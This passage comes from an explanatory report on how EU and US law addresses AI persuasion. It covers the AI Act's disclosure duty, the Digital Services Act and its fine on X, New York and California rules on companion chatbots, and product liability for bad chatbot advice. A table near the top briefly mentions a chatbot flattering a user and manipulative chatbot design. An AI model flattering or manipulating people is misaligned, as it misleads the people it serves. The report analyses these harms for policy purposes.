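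| A chatbot flatters someone who is in the wrong in a quarrel | Doubtful, unless the company designed it to exploit them |
| A user trusts a chatbot and acts on an honest mistake | No, because the chatbot used no manipulative technique |

The last row covers people willingly following wrong answers, which is most of what the advice experiments measured. The researchers planted the errors in those experiments, but nobody plants them in ordinary use, so a law against manipulation would not apply.

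From 2 August 2026, the AI Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Protecting people from being deceived about whom they are talking to is worthwhile in itself, but the evidence on labels gives little reason to expect that the rule will make them harder to persuade. Someone who trusts AI more than people may even become less careful after reading the notice.

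### EU duties on large platforms

Feed algorithms come under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services might harm elections, public debate and users' well-being, and reduce the risks they find. They must give approved researchers access to data and offer at least one version of their feed that does not rely on a profile of the user. The law also forbids designs that deceive or manipulate users. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

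In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X's blue checkmark misled users about which accounts were genuine, that its ad archive was inadequate, and that X had obstructed researchers. The decision did not concern the political effects of X's algorithm.

The evidence only partly supports the right to a feed without profiling. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching X's algorithm off did not undo its effect, so a choice of feed would probably help new users more than long-standing ones. The duty to reduce risks may be more useful because it could lead platforms to adopt rankings like those tested by Stray and colleagues, although those rankings had small effects.

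The law covers online platforms and search engines, so how it applies to chatbots is less clear. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold, and the Commission began considering whether to apply the stricter duties to it.

### Companion chatbots in US states

New York and California were among the first American states to regulate companion chatbots, which offer users something like friendship or romance. New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human.

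California's law, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement on suicide. It also requires a notice that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the company knows a user is a child, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours, and the company must take steps to prevent sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but lawmakers dropped that part.

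Few users seem to mistake the AI for a person, which is the error the reminders address. People in the month-long trials knew they were talking to an AI, and some still grew attached to it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They argue that fluent text gives the impression of a mind behind it, and that knowing the speaker is a machine may not remove this impression. They call it *linguistic pareidolia*, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

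A reminder every three hours would also miss most conversations, since typical use in the trial by Fang and colleagues was only minutes a day. It would reach only very heavy users, who may need it most, but nobody has shown that it changes what they do. The rules on suicide have a stronger rationale because they address a rare but severe harm.

Neither state's law gives much protection to a user who receives ordinary bad advice. Liability for defective products might give more, because it gives companies a reason to prevent errors whether or not anyone intended them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows claims for injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, but not for purely financial losses, such as a month's pay that a woman lost because a chatbot gave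 her the wrong notice period.
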